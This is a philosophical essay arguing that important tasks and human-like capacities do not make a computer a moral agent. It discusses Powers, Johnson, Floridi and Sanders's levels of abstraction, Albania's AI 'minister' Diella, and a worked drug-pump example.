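# Why important tasks and human-like capacities do not make a computer a moral agent

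## What moral agency is and how computers became candidates for it

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong as its own actions. Western philosophers have traditionally reserved the status for human beings, who can choose between courses of action and think about where each would lead. Since about 2000, philosophers in computer ethics, the study of the moral problems computing raises, have argued over whether a computer could be a moral agent too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), most philosophers agree that present machines are not moral agents, if a moral agent is something people could hold morally responsible. They still disagree about whether a future machine could be one, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

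### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that does things rather than only having things happen to it. A fox that raids a henhouse is an agent, but hardly anyone thinks it did wrong. A neighbour who steals a hen is also a moral agent, because he is morally responsible for the theft. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, describe the standard view that adult human beings are moral agents responsible for what they do, while animals, robots and collectives of people are agents without that responsibility.

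A moral patient is a being whose harm or benefit matters morally. Small children are clearly moral patients, so it is wrong to hit a two-year-old, but a two-year-old who hits back has not done wrong in the same sense. The philosopher Thomas Powers (2013) observes in *On the Moral Agency of Computers* that small children lack the rational capability for full agency, even though they presumably have beliefs and desires.

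Which beings count as moral patients depends on the moral theory. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness and suffering they produce, count whatever can feel. Kantians count rational, self-governing beings, and some environmental ethicists count species and ecosystems. Powers thinks computers are unlikely to qualify on any of these theories. In his view, calling a machine a moral agent would not oblige us to respect it or forbid us to switch it off, as people commonly worry, because a machine could act wrongly even if it can't be wronged. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, dismissed moral agents that are not patients as unrealistic, but Powers thinks they did so too quickly.

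According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro object that computers cannot suffer, so nobody could punish them, and that it makes no sense to treat them as responsible agents. This counts against the claim that machines can be responsible, but it counts less against the weaker claim that a machine's action could be both wrong and the machine's own.

### Causing harm and answering for it

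When people say that an earthquake was to blame for thousands of deaths, they mean only that it caused them. Powers notes that moral blame typically requires that someone violated a norm, and no norm applies to an earthquake. Philosophers have long divided bad events on this basis into moral evil, which people bring about, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as floods and disease. Floridi and Sanders's *Artificial Evil* (2001) described the harms of autonomous software as a new, hybrid class.

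A person can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. Most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: the person's conduct contributed to the outcome, she could have known what it might lead to, and she was free to do otherwise. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets the causal condition, but we excuse her. She is still a moral agent, so moral agency does not guarantee moral responsibility. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) reviews the literature on machines and finds that many writers treat agency as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient.

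Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility, though the words are near synonyms in ordinary English and some philosophers use them that way. For them, an agent is accountable for a morally good or bad action if it is the source of that action, and responsible only if it also deserves praise or blame. For example, a search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried hiker is the source of something good, and its handler will reward it, but it has earned no moral credit. By contrast, the philosopher Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, counts anything with the properties needed to be accountable for its behaviour as a moral agent, and tries to identify those properties. Two people who agree on every fact about a machine can therefore disagree about whether it is accountable because they use the word differently.

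### Intentionality, intention and autonomy

In everyday English, "intentional" means "on purpose". Philosophers use the noun "intentionality" much more broadly, for the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a fear of spiders is about spiders, though neither is a plan to do anything. An intention, the state of being set on doing something such as taking an umbrella, is one of many kinds of intentional state.

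The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), uses an example to show why the difference between having intentionality and intending to act matters. John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun within reach. John picks it up and fires, while Jack does nothing. Johnson says John has an "intending to act" that Jack lacks, and she traces it to John's freedom. She grants that computers have intentionality, since their designers built them to respond to and change particular things in the world, but she denies that a computer ever intends to do anything.

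"Autonomy" is even more confusing, because engineers and moral philosophers tend to use it differently. Engineers call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous because it picks its own route without anyone steering it, but they don't call a drone autonomous when a pilot flies it by remote control. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, the philosopher John Sullins explicitly adopts this engineering sense, in which no other agent directly controls the machine. He doubts that even humans have a more radical kind of autonomy. Moral philosophers usually use the word to mean governing oneself by reasons. For Kant, a person is autonomous when she follows reason over both her inclinations and outside pressure, as when a smoker quits despite her craving because she thinks she ought to. Steering itself doesn't mean that a vacuum cleaner governs itself by reasons. Behdadi and Munthe found "autonomy" misleading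 enough to replace it with "independence" when they restated Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency. An argument that moves from autonomous weapons to autonomous moral agents probably uses the word in two different senses.

### How the question arose

A few philosophers began writing about the subject in the 1990s. Peter Danielson published *Artificial Morality* in 1992. In 1997 Daniel Dennett asked who would be to blame for the killings by HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He answered that HAL itself could be a murderer, provided it had beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Dennett thought no computer of the time met that condition but saw no reason why a later one could not. In 2000 Colin Allen and two co-authors published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", and "artificial moral agent" became the usual term for a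 machine with moral agency.

Many early participants saw the debate mainly as an interesting place to apply philosophical theory. Behdadi and Munthe say this changed in the first two decades of this century, as increasingly independent systems went into hospitals, finance, transport and the military. An older practical problem is that computer accidents often leave nobody obvious to blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients, three of whom eventually died. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and overconfidence in the design, and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

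Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, widened the class of moral agents to include software, which they offered as a way to stop searching for someone to blame. Their definition did not require free will, mental states or responsibility, and they called the result "mind-less morality". Critics answered that it excuses designers from responsibility. Grodzinsky and colleagues (2008) argued in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* that an artificial agent may look like a moral agent to its user. But they argued that, from the designer's point of view, a program that cannot alter the table of rules that controls it is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility.

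Johnson, who became the best-known opponent of computer moral agency, wrote that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She compares them to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. People designed the landmine to explode and soldiers laid it there, so their intentions help explain the death, which would not be true of a death in an earthquake. But the landmine is not a murderer. Johnson thinks the same holds for a program that learns, since it learns in the way its programmers arranged. Selmer Bringsjord reached a similar conclusion about a laboratory robot called PERI, whose program makes it either hold on to a globe or drop it. He argued that the robot chooses nothing if the programmers fix the outcome, and that adding a random element would not change this, because chance would then decide.

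Sullins replied that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry program human beings too, so by Bringsjord's standard we would not be moral agents either. He thought even the modest robots of his day could qualify as moral agents when described in the right way. James Moor, and later Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, were also hopeful about robot moral agency, but with more qualifications. Joseph Emile Nadeau held that a free action must rest on fully worked-out reasons and that only a strictly logical reasoner can manage this, so robots would be the first moral agents on Earth.

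Behdadi and Munthe sort most of this debate into two camps. The "standard" camp, led by Johnson, requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness. The "functionalist" camp, led by Floridi and Sanders, requires only certain kinds of behaviour and reaction. Behdadi and Munthe think the key concepts are so confused that it is often unclear whether the two sides are answering the same question. They would rather ask which human practices, such as assigning responsibility, should include machines. The older debate has continued, however, and in 2026 Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri assessed Floridi's case in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*.

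### What Powers argues

In their earlier *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers treated certain programs, such as tax-preparation software, as acting on someone else's behalf, but did not claim that any computer was a genuine moral agent. Powers's 2013 paper goes much further.

Powers identifies two lines of thought in the literature, which often appear together. The first, which he calls the Domain-Function view, is that computers act in domains where much is at stake, such as medicine, finance and war. The second, the Simulacrum view, is that their capacities have begun to resemble human autonomy, intention and responsibility. Powers holds that neither settles whether a computer is a moral agent, because both leave out what must happen inside the computer when it acts. He wants to return to an older philosophy of action, in which an action belongs to an agent when the agent's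 own intentional states cause it. On this account, a computer is a moral agent if it has such states and they cause it to harm or benefit a moral patient, even if it is not conscious or even intelligent.

His complaint about neglecting the inside of the machine fits Floridi and Sanders, who deliberately leave out mental states, better than it fits Johnson, whose whole case against computers rests on what she thinks is missing inside them. Johnson and Powers start from nearly the same theory of action, part of which they developed together, but reach opposite conclusions about whether a computer could ever satisfy it.

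Powers calls himself optimistic about machines, although his abstract rejects the two most popular considerations in their favour. He thinks these are the wrong evidence, but he still expects that computers will come to act intentionally on reasoned moral decisions, "someday soon" with a question mark. He says he can find no moral difference between the agency of a human being and that of a computer with the right intentional states. He does not name any machine of 2013 as a moral agent, and he declines to guess when the necessary advances will come.

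His optimism depends on the assumption, which he states but does not defend, that whatever allowed human beings to become moral agents is entirely material and subject to the laws of physics. In his words, "there is no ghost; we are all machine." If human beings are not moral agents because of a soul, then lacking one cannot disqualify a computer. He infers that a computer could, in principle, have every ability that moral agency requires.

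Powers still has to show that a computer could have intentional states of its own, and materialism alone does not establish this. Digestion is a wholly physical process, but no program digests anything, however well it models a stomach. A materialist could likewise hold that brains produce beliefs and intentions through their particular chemistry, and that a digital computer never will. Materialism does remove the objection that machines are disqualified simply because they are physical. It does not answer Johnson's objection, which appeals to a freedom in human action that she herself calls mysterious. She says we have no way of knowing whether anything in a computer is like it.

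## The argument from the important work computers are given

Computers help to decide who gets a loan, how much radiation a tumour receives and which aircraft lands first. Powers traces their entry into such work to better functional capacities, meaning the things a system can do, such as navigating, diagnosing, and recognising faces or speech. As these improved, people took the machines "off the leash" and let them work without direct control. The domain argument treats this as a reason to think that some computers are moral agents. Powers describes it loosely, as a factor that has influenced other philosophers, but it needs roughly three premises:

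1. Computers act in domains where what they do can seriously harm or benefit people.
2. People let them act there because their functional capacities have grown.
3. Anything that acts in such a domain with such capacities is a moral agent.

If all three are true, some computers are moral agents.

Computers clearly do act where much is at stake, if "act" only means doing something. Stahl pointed out in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) that even cash machines deal with people without instructions for each exchange, and that a computer can start actions that affect someone's rights and obligations. It is less clear that people let computers do this because the machines' capacities have grown. People also hand work to machines because machines are cheap, or because a minister wants publicity. But the argument mostly depends on the claim that anything with the right capacities in an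 important domain is a moral agent, and that claim is false.

A pacemaker monitors the heart and sends an electrical pulse when a beat fails to arrive. It does this without human input, and the patient may die if it fails. An autopilot can hold an airliner on course with 300 people on board. Both perform difficult tasks on which lives depend, but neither is a plausible moral agent. When a pacemaker fails, the patient's family may have a complaint against the manufacturer, but they don't accuse the pacemaker of wrongdoing.

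A defender of the argument could limit it to machines that plan, learn or converse. The argument would then depend on those capacities, and the importance of the work would no longer matter. A program that plans and converses about model railways would have as good a claim to moral agency as one that does so in an intensive care unit. The defender would also have to explain why planning or conversing makes something a moral agent. The obvious explanation is that human moral agents do these things, which is the simulacrum argument.

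Permission to do important work doesn't make a computer a moral agent either. A surgeon is a moral agent before a hospital hires her, and she remains one if it sacks her. The people who run a hospital decide whether a computer may work there, and they can reverse that decision without changing anything about the computer.

I suspect much of the argument's pull comes from the word "act".

The argument has not shown that computers act for reasons of their own. Something that acts in this sense in an important domain may well be a moral agent. Computers do act in important domains if acting only means doing something, but a pacemaker does too, and it is not a moral agent.

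### Permission and capacity in current cases

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as a member of his cabinet. According to Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025), he promised that Diella would decide all public tenders, the competitions through which governments award contracts, and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Until then Diella had helped people obtain documents as an assistant on a government website.

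However, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. Three days after the decree, parliament saw a video in which the avatar said something close to the domain argument: "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function."

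Diella's function turned out to be small. Transitions' *Albania's AI Turn* quotes a written reply in which Rama's office said that Diella makes no administrative or legal decisions autonomously and that responsibility stays with whoever uses it. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) still described it as a chatbot working within defined parameters. In a speech published on an Albanian government page, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on a new electronic procurement system was ready to begin. Diella is to supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids, while people still make the decisions.

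So Diella got the title without the powers, and there is no public evidence that it could have used them well. If an important post made a computer a moral agent, Rama's promise would have made Diella a candidate for moral agency and his office's letter would have disqualified it, even if its code stayed the same. Neither the promise nor the letter is evidence of whether anything in Diella could count as its own reason for preferring one bid to another.

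Software that runs errands for its users already has more freedom. Desai and Riedl (2026) describe products marketed as able to carry out tasks, even by taking over a user's computer, in a market that some estimates put above $400 billion. Such an agent might buy a non-refundable flight for the wrong week. The user gave it permission by handing over her card details, and it was able to find and pay for a flight. Her loss is real, and she is a moral patient. But none of this shows whether the agent bought the ticket for a reason of its own or ran a procedure in which the only reasons were hers and the developer's.

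Some naval guns, once the crew switches them to automatic mode, track incoming missiles by radar and fire without waiting for an order. The crew decides when to allow this, and may do so because the gun is fast and accurate. Governments have spent years negotiating over how much of the decision to kill they should permit machines to make. A treaty banning a weapon would not alter its targeting software, so it would not change whether the software had reasons of its own.

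### Hiring for a new post

Powers compares the people who deploy an advanced computer to an employer filling a completely new position. An applicant's previous jobs and skills are relevant, but neither guarantees that she can do this job. For example, a brilliant trial lawyer may make a poor judge.

The comparison understates the problem with the domain argument. An employer assumes the applicant is a moral agent and wonders only whether she is competent. With a computer, both questions are open, and settling whether it is competent would not help settle whether it is a moral agent.

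Powers thinks the domains computers work in have some relevance. He says that what computers can do, and how much people allow them to do, "run along side of" our judgments of moral agency. He expects machines' moral abilities to improve gradually, as engineers respond to computers that do more and can kill more easily. He doubts that anyone will design moral agency directly, like a software module. On his view, the crucial step is the ability to recognise other agents and value moral patients, which requires intentionality.

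He worries about domains that "get in front of" moral agency, where economic and efficiency arguments favor giving computers tasks before they have the safety and moral discernment we would expect of the best human agents. He adds that such arguments encourage people to overestimate what the machines can do. For example, a hospital might replace its night-time triage nurse with a program because the program costs less. A year later, a manager might assume that the program has good judgment because the hospital trusts it with triage, even though the hospital never tested its judgment.

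Powers sets a high standard here. Hospitals employ many doctors who fall short of the best human moral agents, and a program that makes fewer mistakes than a tired doctor might save lives without any moral discernment, as pacemakers already do. His warning is most convincing for work that requires moral judgment, such as deciding whether a person on a battlefield is trying to surrender.

### What a good record is evidence of

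A more careful defender would say that a long and successful record in important work is evidence that a computer is a moral agent, even though the work doesn't make it one. We do trust an experienced judge partly because of her record.

A good record is evidence that a machine is reliable, at least in cases like those it has already handled. It is evidence of moral agency only if a machine with reasons of its own would be more likely to achieve that record than a machine without them. Suppose a triage program sorts 99 patients in 100 correctly. If engineers could get the same score from a program with no reasons of its own, the score is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's opinion about the program's agency. Engineers have built autopilots that perform well without reasons of their own. Some tasks may be impossible to do well without such reasons, but anyone defending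 the argument would have to say which tasks these are and why.

Moral agents can also do their jobs badly. An official who sells contracts to his friends is still a moral agent, because his decisions are wrong and they are his own.

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) argues that AI researchers often assume a "mechanistic" view of agency, on which whether a system is an agent depends on what it can do with the information it has. Dai finds this view in studies that put moral dilemmas to language models and compare their answers with people's. In one, researchers gave GPT-4 a psychological test of moral development and found that it scored in the range of a graduate student. Dai may read too much into some of this work, because researchers can measure a model's answers without assuming that it is an agent. Dai acknowledges that researchers who studied the political opinions in models' answers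 explicitly avoided claiming that the models had opinions of their own.

Dai takes the definition of an agent from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires them to be, and the capacity to intervene when the two don't match. A robot arm instructed to move a bowl to the sink seems to qualify. Its camera and model represent the kitchen, the instruction sets the goal, and the arm moves the bowl.

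List and Pettit set further conditions for holding an agent morally responsible. The agent must face a choice between good and bad options, be able to judge them, and control which one it takes. Dai argues that language models generally lack this control, because writing that one action is better than another is not the same as doing either. This argument was stronger when models mostly produced text, since an agent that can operate its user's computer can make a purchase as well as recommend one.

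Dai's other argument comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor and applies to machines that act as well as to machines that write. We say a computer is calculating the payroll only because its users want the payroll done. If someone ran the same program to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi. Taylor calls this a "derivative purpose" and contrasts it with the original purposes of people and animals. Making the computer faster would not change whose purpose it serves. This is a good objection to inferring a machine's purposes from the work it is given. It doesn't prove that a machine could never come to have purposes of its own, and Powers thinks one could.

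Dai would rather ask whether a model makes a good therapist than whether it makes a good person. When a doctor commits malpractice, we may think badly of her character, but we hold her to account by the standards of her profession. We can likewise judge a machine's work by the standards of its field, even if the machine is not a moral agent.

### Whether it helps to treat computers as responsible

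One could also argue that we should treat computers as if they were moral agents, without trying to prove that they are. Stahl collects several reasons for giving computers an independent moral status. He denies, however, that the computers of his day were moral agents, mainly because they did not capture the meaning of the data they processed. He points out that computers can take part in explicit moral decisions and that some writers imagine them as judges. He also cites the Pathfinder robot, which had to be highly autonomous because nobody on Earth could control it on Mars in real time.

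Another argument on Stahl's list is that human beings may no longer be able to live up to ethical expectations, while computers could. Rama's promise of incorruptible tenders has the same appeal, since a computer has no relatives to favour and no use for money. But being unable to take a bribe doesn't make a computer honest, any more than it makes a padlock honest. The people around the computer can still be bribed. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders. In August 2026 the investigation was still open and had produced no indictments, and Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question.

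The most practical argument is that we cannot reduce everything machines do to the actions of particular people, so holding the computer responsible is a manageable solution. Maritime law does something similar when it lets a creditor bring a claim against a ship. This is convenient because a court can seize and sell the ship, but it doesn't imply that the ship did anything wrong. Likewise, even if it were useful to treat a computer as responsible, that would not show that it had acted wrongly. The usefulness is also doubtful, because a program usually has no assets to seize.

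Stahl also notes the objection that people could use a machine's moral status to evade their own responsibility. Diella has already prompted this worry. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* repeats an observer's joke: "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot."

In *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, an essay in The Nation, the philosopher Samir Chopra argues that it is dangerous to assume that programs cannot know anything, because companies benefit from that assumption. A company can use software to scan people's email and act on the results, yet maintain that nobody has intruded, since only humans can know things. In *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, a reply to a reader, Chopra (2014) added that the law could deal with this by treating programs as legal agents without making them legal persons.

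Stahl's and Chopra's objections are both about how to hold companies and governments responsible for what their software does. A legislature could do that by making a company liable for whatever its programs do or find out, without having to decide whether a program can act wrongly.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

A stockbroker buys shares for a client, and a lawyer argues a client's case. Each pursues someone else's interests within the limits of a role. Johnson and Powers call this surrogate agency and think it is a good model for many computer programs. For example, a user of tax software enters her income and receipts, and the program works out a return on her behalf. The aim is hers, and she expects the program to stay within certain limits.

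If a stockbroker is careless or exceeds her authority, the client can sue. Johnson and Powers suggest that computer agents need standards of diligence and authority too, perhaps before anyone puts them into operation. They also point out that human agents often have to gather and update the information they need, whereas whether a program has adequate information depends on the program and on the person it serves. Tax software that uses last year's rates will produce a wrong return however carefully the user fills in the form.

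Desai and Riedl take a related approach to today's AI agents. They use the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to identify what could go wrong, and then ask how computer science could prevent it. They prefer this to imposing rules made for humans on software.

It is unclear how much moral agency the surrogate model gives a computer. Johnson and Powers's published chapter is meant to "reveal the moral agency of computers", according to its summary, but Powers wrote in 2013 that he and Johnson had not claimed that computers were genuine moral agents. These statements are compatible if the chapter used "agency" in a limited sense, meaning that the standards of a role apply to what the program does.

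The analogy doesn't support a stronger conclusion. A stockbroker is already a moral agent before she has any clients, and her role only adds to her duties. She can refuse to trade on inside information, and if she does trade on it, the client's request is a poor excuse. Tax software may also refuse to submit a return, for instance because a box is empty. To show that it refused for a reason of its own, we would need to know more about the software than that it works for a client.

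### Whether anyone holds the argument

It is hard to find a philosopher who relies on the domain argument alone, and Powers does not name one. Johnson accepts that computers do increasingly important work but denies that they are moral agents. Sullins, who discusses a robot nurse, also appeals to the robot's resemblance to human agents. Floridi and Sanders stress the importance of what software does, but they define a moral agent separately. Stahl offers his list as a reason to take the possibility seriously. The argument on its own is more typical of publicity, such as the line in Diella's video.

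Powers presents the importance of computers' work as a consideration that sways people, and it can sway even those who would never defend it as a proof. A reader who has just learned that a machine chooses targets may accept a weaker argument for its moral agency than she would for a machine that sorts parcels. Powers's criticism is therefore relevant even if nobody argues that important work alone makes a computer a moral agent.

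The domain a computer works in also matters in Powers's own account, because an agent is a moral agent only if its actions harm or benefit a moral patient. A chess computer that really intended to beat its opponent would be an agent, but not yet a moral agent if losing did the opponent no harm. Putting it in charge of a hospital's drug pumps would enable it to harm moral patients, but this could make it a moral agent only if it already had intentions.

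## Moral agency defined without a mind

For Floridi and Sanders, a moral agent only has to change in certain ways that an observer can record, and be able to cause good or harm. They could therefore judge whether a computer in charge of drug pumps was a moral agent without knowing whether it had any intentions. Their account is the most exact attempt to define moral agency by function alone, and its concepts come from the part of computer science that describes programs mathematically.

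### What an observer records

Floridi and Sanders think arguments about agents make no progress because people rarely say which features of a thing they mean. They imagine three people talking about an object that a listener can't see. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says the engine isn't the original. Carole, an economist, says the spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car, and the three don't contradict one another, because each describes different features.

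Each feature is an observable, which is a variable that can hold only a specified kind of value, together with a statement of what it represents. The number of previous owners, for example, is an observable whose value must be a whole number. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A buyer who checks everything that Anne and Ben check works at a lower, more concrete level than either of them.

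A system's state is the set of values its observables have at a given moment. A transition system is a set of states and the transitions between them. A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or produces output, and internal otherwise. The same event can be external at one level and internal at another. For example, if an observer records a car's speed but not the position of the accelerator, the car seems to speed up by itself.

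### When a system is an agent

In the broadest sense an agent is anything that brings about a change, which would include an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders narrow this with three criteria, and they judge each one only by the observables at the chosen level:

1. Interactivity: the system and its environment act on each other, so that the system changes state in response to a stimulus.
2. Autonomy: the system can change state without a stimulus.
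3. Adaptability: the system's interactions can change its transition rules, the rules by which it changes state.

A rock filmed for half a minute meets none of these criteria. A pendulum meets only the autonomy criterion, because it keeps swinging without being pushed. This sense of autonomy is weaker than even the engineers' sense, since it includes a pendulum, which doesn't steer.

Their best example is Menace, a noughts-and-crosses player that Donald Michie made from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stands for a position in the game, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. An operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator takes away a bead for each move it made. After a draw he doubles those beads, and after a win he quadruples them, so that Menace eventually stops losing.

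Someone who watches a single game can't see Menace learn, so at that level it isn't adaptable and isn't an agent. Someone who watches a long tournament sees that its way of choosing moves changes, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who also opens the boxes and reads the manual sees that the beads are part of Menace's state and that the operator followed the same instructions for using them throughout, so at that level it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept all three results.

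### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent a moral agent if it is capable of such an action. To test this, they imagine watching a hospital through a security camera. Two figures on the screen, H and W, record a patient's condition, make changes on their own initiative, and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who can't tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

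The camera may fail to record what distinguishes the two figures, just as it would fail to show the difference between water and vinegar. Floridi and Sanders expect this objection and consider what might be missing. If a critic says goals are missing, they would add goal-directed behaviour to the observables, and both figures would still pass. If the critic says freedom is missing, they answer that an artificial agent could have acted differently had it chosen differently. But this assumes that the machine chooses, which is part of what the critic doubts. If the critic says mental states are missing, they answer mainly that nobody can observe mental states reliably.

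Floridi and Sanders judge whether an agent is good or evil with a threshold function, which calculates a single value from the values of all the observables. People agree on a maximum for that value, called the tolerance. An agent is good if all its actions stay within the tolerance and evil if any action exceeds it. For an email filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. They also apply the test to Menace, a noughts-and-crosses player, as the opponent in a commercial computer game. On their account, Menace behaves unethically if it still loses after a set number of practice games, since players might find it too easy and stop buying the game. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but it is hard to see why playing noughts and crosses badly would be evil.

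Exceeding the tolerance makes an agent accountable in their sense, but not responsible, which would also require the right intentional states. Besides the rescue dog, they cite small children, whose behaviour parents judge before the children can be responsible for it, and Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid doing either. These are good examples of accountability without responsibility, but the dog, the children and Oedipus all have minds. Oedipus meant to strike the man on the road and didn't know the man was his father, whereas a matchbox computer has no beliefs at all.

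### A drug pump with a limit of 10 mg an hour

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient a painkiller through a drip. Every morning at eight she enters a pain score from 0 to 10, and the pump sets its rate in mg an hour by multiplying the score by a number that starts at 1. If her score hasn't fallen since the previous morning, the pump raises the multiplier by 0.5 before setting the rate. Every four hours after that, it lowers the rate by 1 mg an hour without new input. Her doctors have decided she should never get more than 10 mg an hour.

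She enters 6 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. On Monday the pump starts at 6 × 1 = 6 mg an hour. Because her pain hasn't improved, it starts at 6 × 1.5 = 9 on Tuesday and at 6 × 2 = 12 on Wednesday.

For a nurse who records the scores and rates, the pump meets all three criteria. It is interactive because it takes in a score and delivers a drug, autonomous because it lowers its rate without a new score, and adaptable because the same score of 6 leads to a different rate each day. Since it can harm the patient, it is also a moral agent. If the threshold function returns the hourly rate and the tolerance is 10, the pump is good on Monday and Tuesday and becomes evil at eight on Wednesday.

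Other observers get other verdicts on the same 12 mg:

| What the observer records | What the observer finds | Is the pump an agent? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and rate on Wednesday only | A score of 6 leads to 12 mg, which then declines | No, because no rule changes | Over the limit, but no agent to judge |
| Scores and rates from Monday to Wednesday | The same score leads to 6, then 9, then 12 mg | Yes | Evil |
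| Scores, rates, the multiplier and the program | One fixed rule, which includes raising the multiplier | No, because no rule changes | Over the limit, but no agent to judge |

Whether the pump counts as good also depends on the limit. If the doctors had set it at 15, the pump would have counted as good all week without any change to its program. If the patient's kidneys were failing and she died on Tuesday at 9 mg an hour, the pump would have counted as good when it killed her. Floridi and Sanders could fix this with a better function, like the one in their hospital thermostat example, which measures the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. That would bring the verdict closer to what matters to the patient, but it would still be a verdict on the outcome.

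The calculation includes no reason for acting. It uses a pain score, a rate, a multiplier and a limit, none of which has to be the pump's belief that the patient is suffering or its desire to help her. If a nurse had set the drip to 12 mg by hand, it would matter a great deal whether she misread the chart, wanted the patient dead, or judged that the pain justified the risk. The threshold would give the same result in all three cases. Floridi and Sanders would consider her reasons only when asking whether she was responsible.

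Requiring adaptability also gives an odd result. Suppose a technician switches off the learning on Wednesday afternoon, and the multiplier stays at 2. On Thursday the patient enters 6 and again gets 12 mg, the same overdose as the day before. Someone who began recording on Thursday would never see the rule change, and so would conclude that the machine is not an agent. Whether a machine's rules can change has little to do with whether an overdose is the machine's own wrong. A machine whose rules can change does need closer watching, because its past behaviour is a poorer guide to what it will do next.

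### Who chooses the level

The engineer who has read the program knows more about the pump than the nurse does, so it is strange to let the nurse's description decide whether the pump is an agent. Floridi and Sanders reply that a level of abstraction that hides the code is appropriate because most people can't inspect the code of the software they use. On that view, the pump would stop being an agent for the nurse once the manufacturer published the program and she read it, but whether the pump wronged the patient shouldn't depend on what the nurse has read.

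In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf insist on the designer's view even for a program that can completely modify its own table of rules and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. They argue that its designer still has strong moral responsibility for what it does. The pump can change its multiplier, but an engineer decided that the multiplier should go up by 0.5 whenever the pain persists, and she could have set the pump to stop at 10 mg.

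Floridi and Sanders can accept most of this. They claim only that the pump is accountable, so they can still blame the engineer. They also have a good reply to anyone who thinks the designer's view shows that the pump never really learned. If a neuroscientist could record every state of a nurse's brain, her learning might also turn out to be a change of state under fixed physical laws. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether anyone could describe a person so completely. If it is possible, then letting the most detailed description always decide whether something learns would disqualify humans as well as pumps. The nurse's brain had no designer, which affects who else is to blame for her mistakes but doesn't make her learning any more real.

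Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller raised a different objection in 2008, which Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri endorse. Johnson and Miller argue that morality already works at a particular level, with its own concepts and standards. Floridi and Sanders therefore can't extend moral agency to machines just by moving to a more abstract level, unless they give an independent reason for preferring it. The one test they offer is that human beings must count as moral agents at the right level. But human beings would also pass at a level that included whether someone acts on her beliefs, so the test doesn't favour a level that leaves beliefs out.

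Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that Floridi slides from "this system is a moral agent at one level of abstraction" to "this system really is a moral agent". They say that describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker doesn't give it a mind. Floridi would deny this slide, because he thinks nothing is an agent except at some level of abstraction. He compares asking whether something is really an agent to asking whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, which a botanist and a farmer can answer differently without either being wrong.

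The comparison is fair for tomatoes, because the botanist and the farmer want to know different things, but the nurse and the engineer may both want to know whether the pump did something wrong. If the answer is yes at the nurse's level and no at the engineer's, they need a way to choose between the levels. Floridi and Sanders say levels can be ranked by how informative they are or how much they explain. By those standards the engineer's level looks better, since it explains why the rate went up and would have let the nurse predict the 12 mg on Monday.

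### Moral agency or moral influence

Floridi and Sanders say that people can deal with an artificial agent that has caused harm by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it from the network, or deleting it without a backup. These measures would make sense for a dangerous pump whether or not it was an agent. Floridi and Sanders compare them to raising the banks of a river that floods, which nobody regards as punishment.

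This suggests that they have defined a kind of cause that matters morally and mislabeled it moral agency. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, calls anything that helps to determine a morally significant outcome or influences how people behave a moral factor. A speed bump is a moral factor because it makes drivers slow down, and so is a pothole that has the same effect. The speed bump is an intentional factor, since someone put it there for that purpose, while the pothole is accidental. When the pump gives 12 mg, it is an accidental factor in Brey's terms, because nobody intended the overdose, and a negative one, because it works against the patient's safety.

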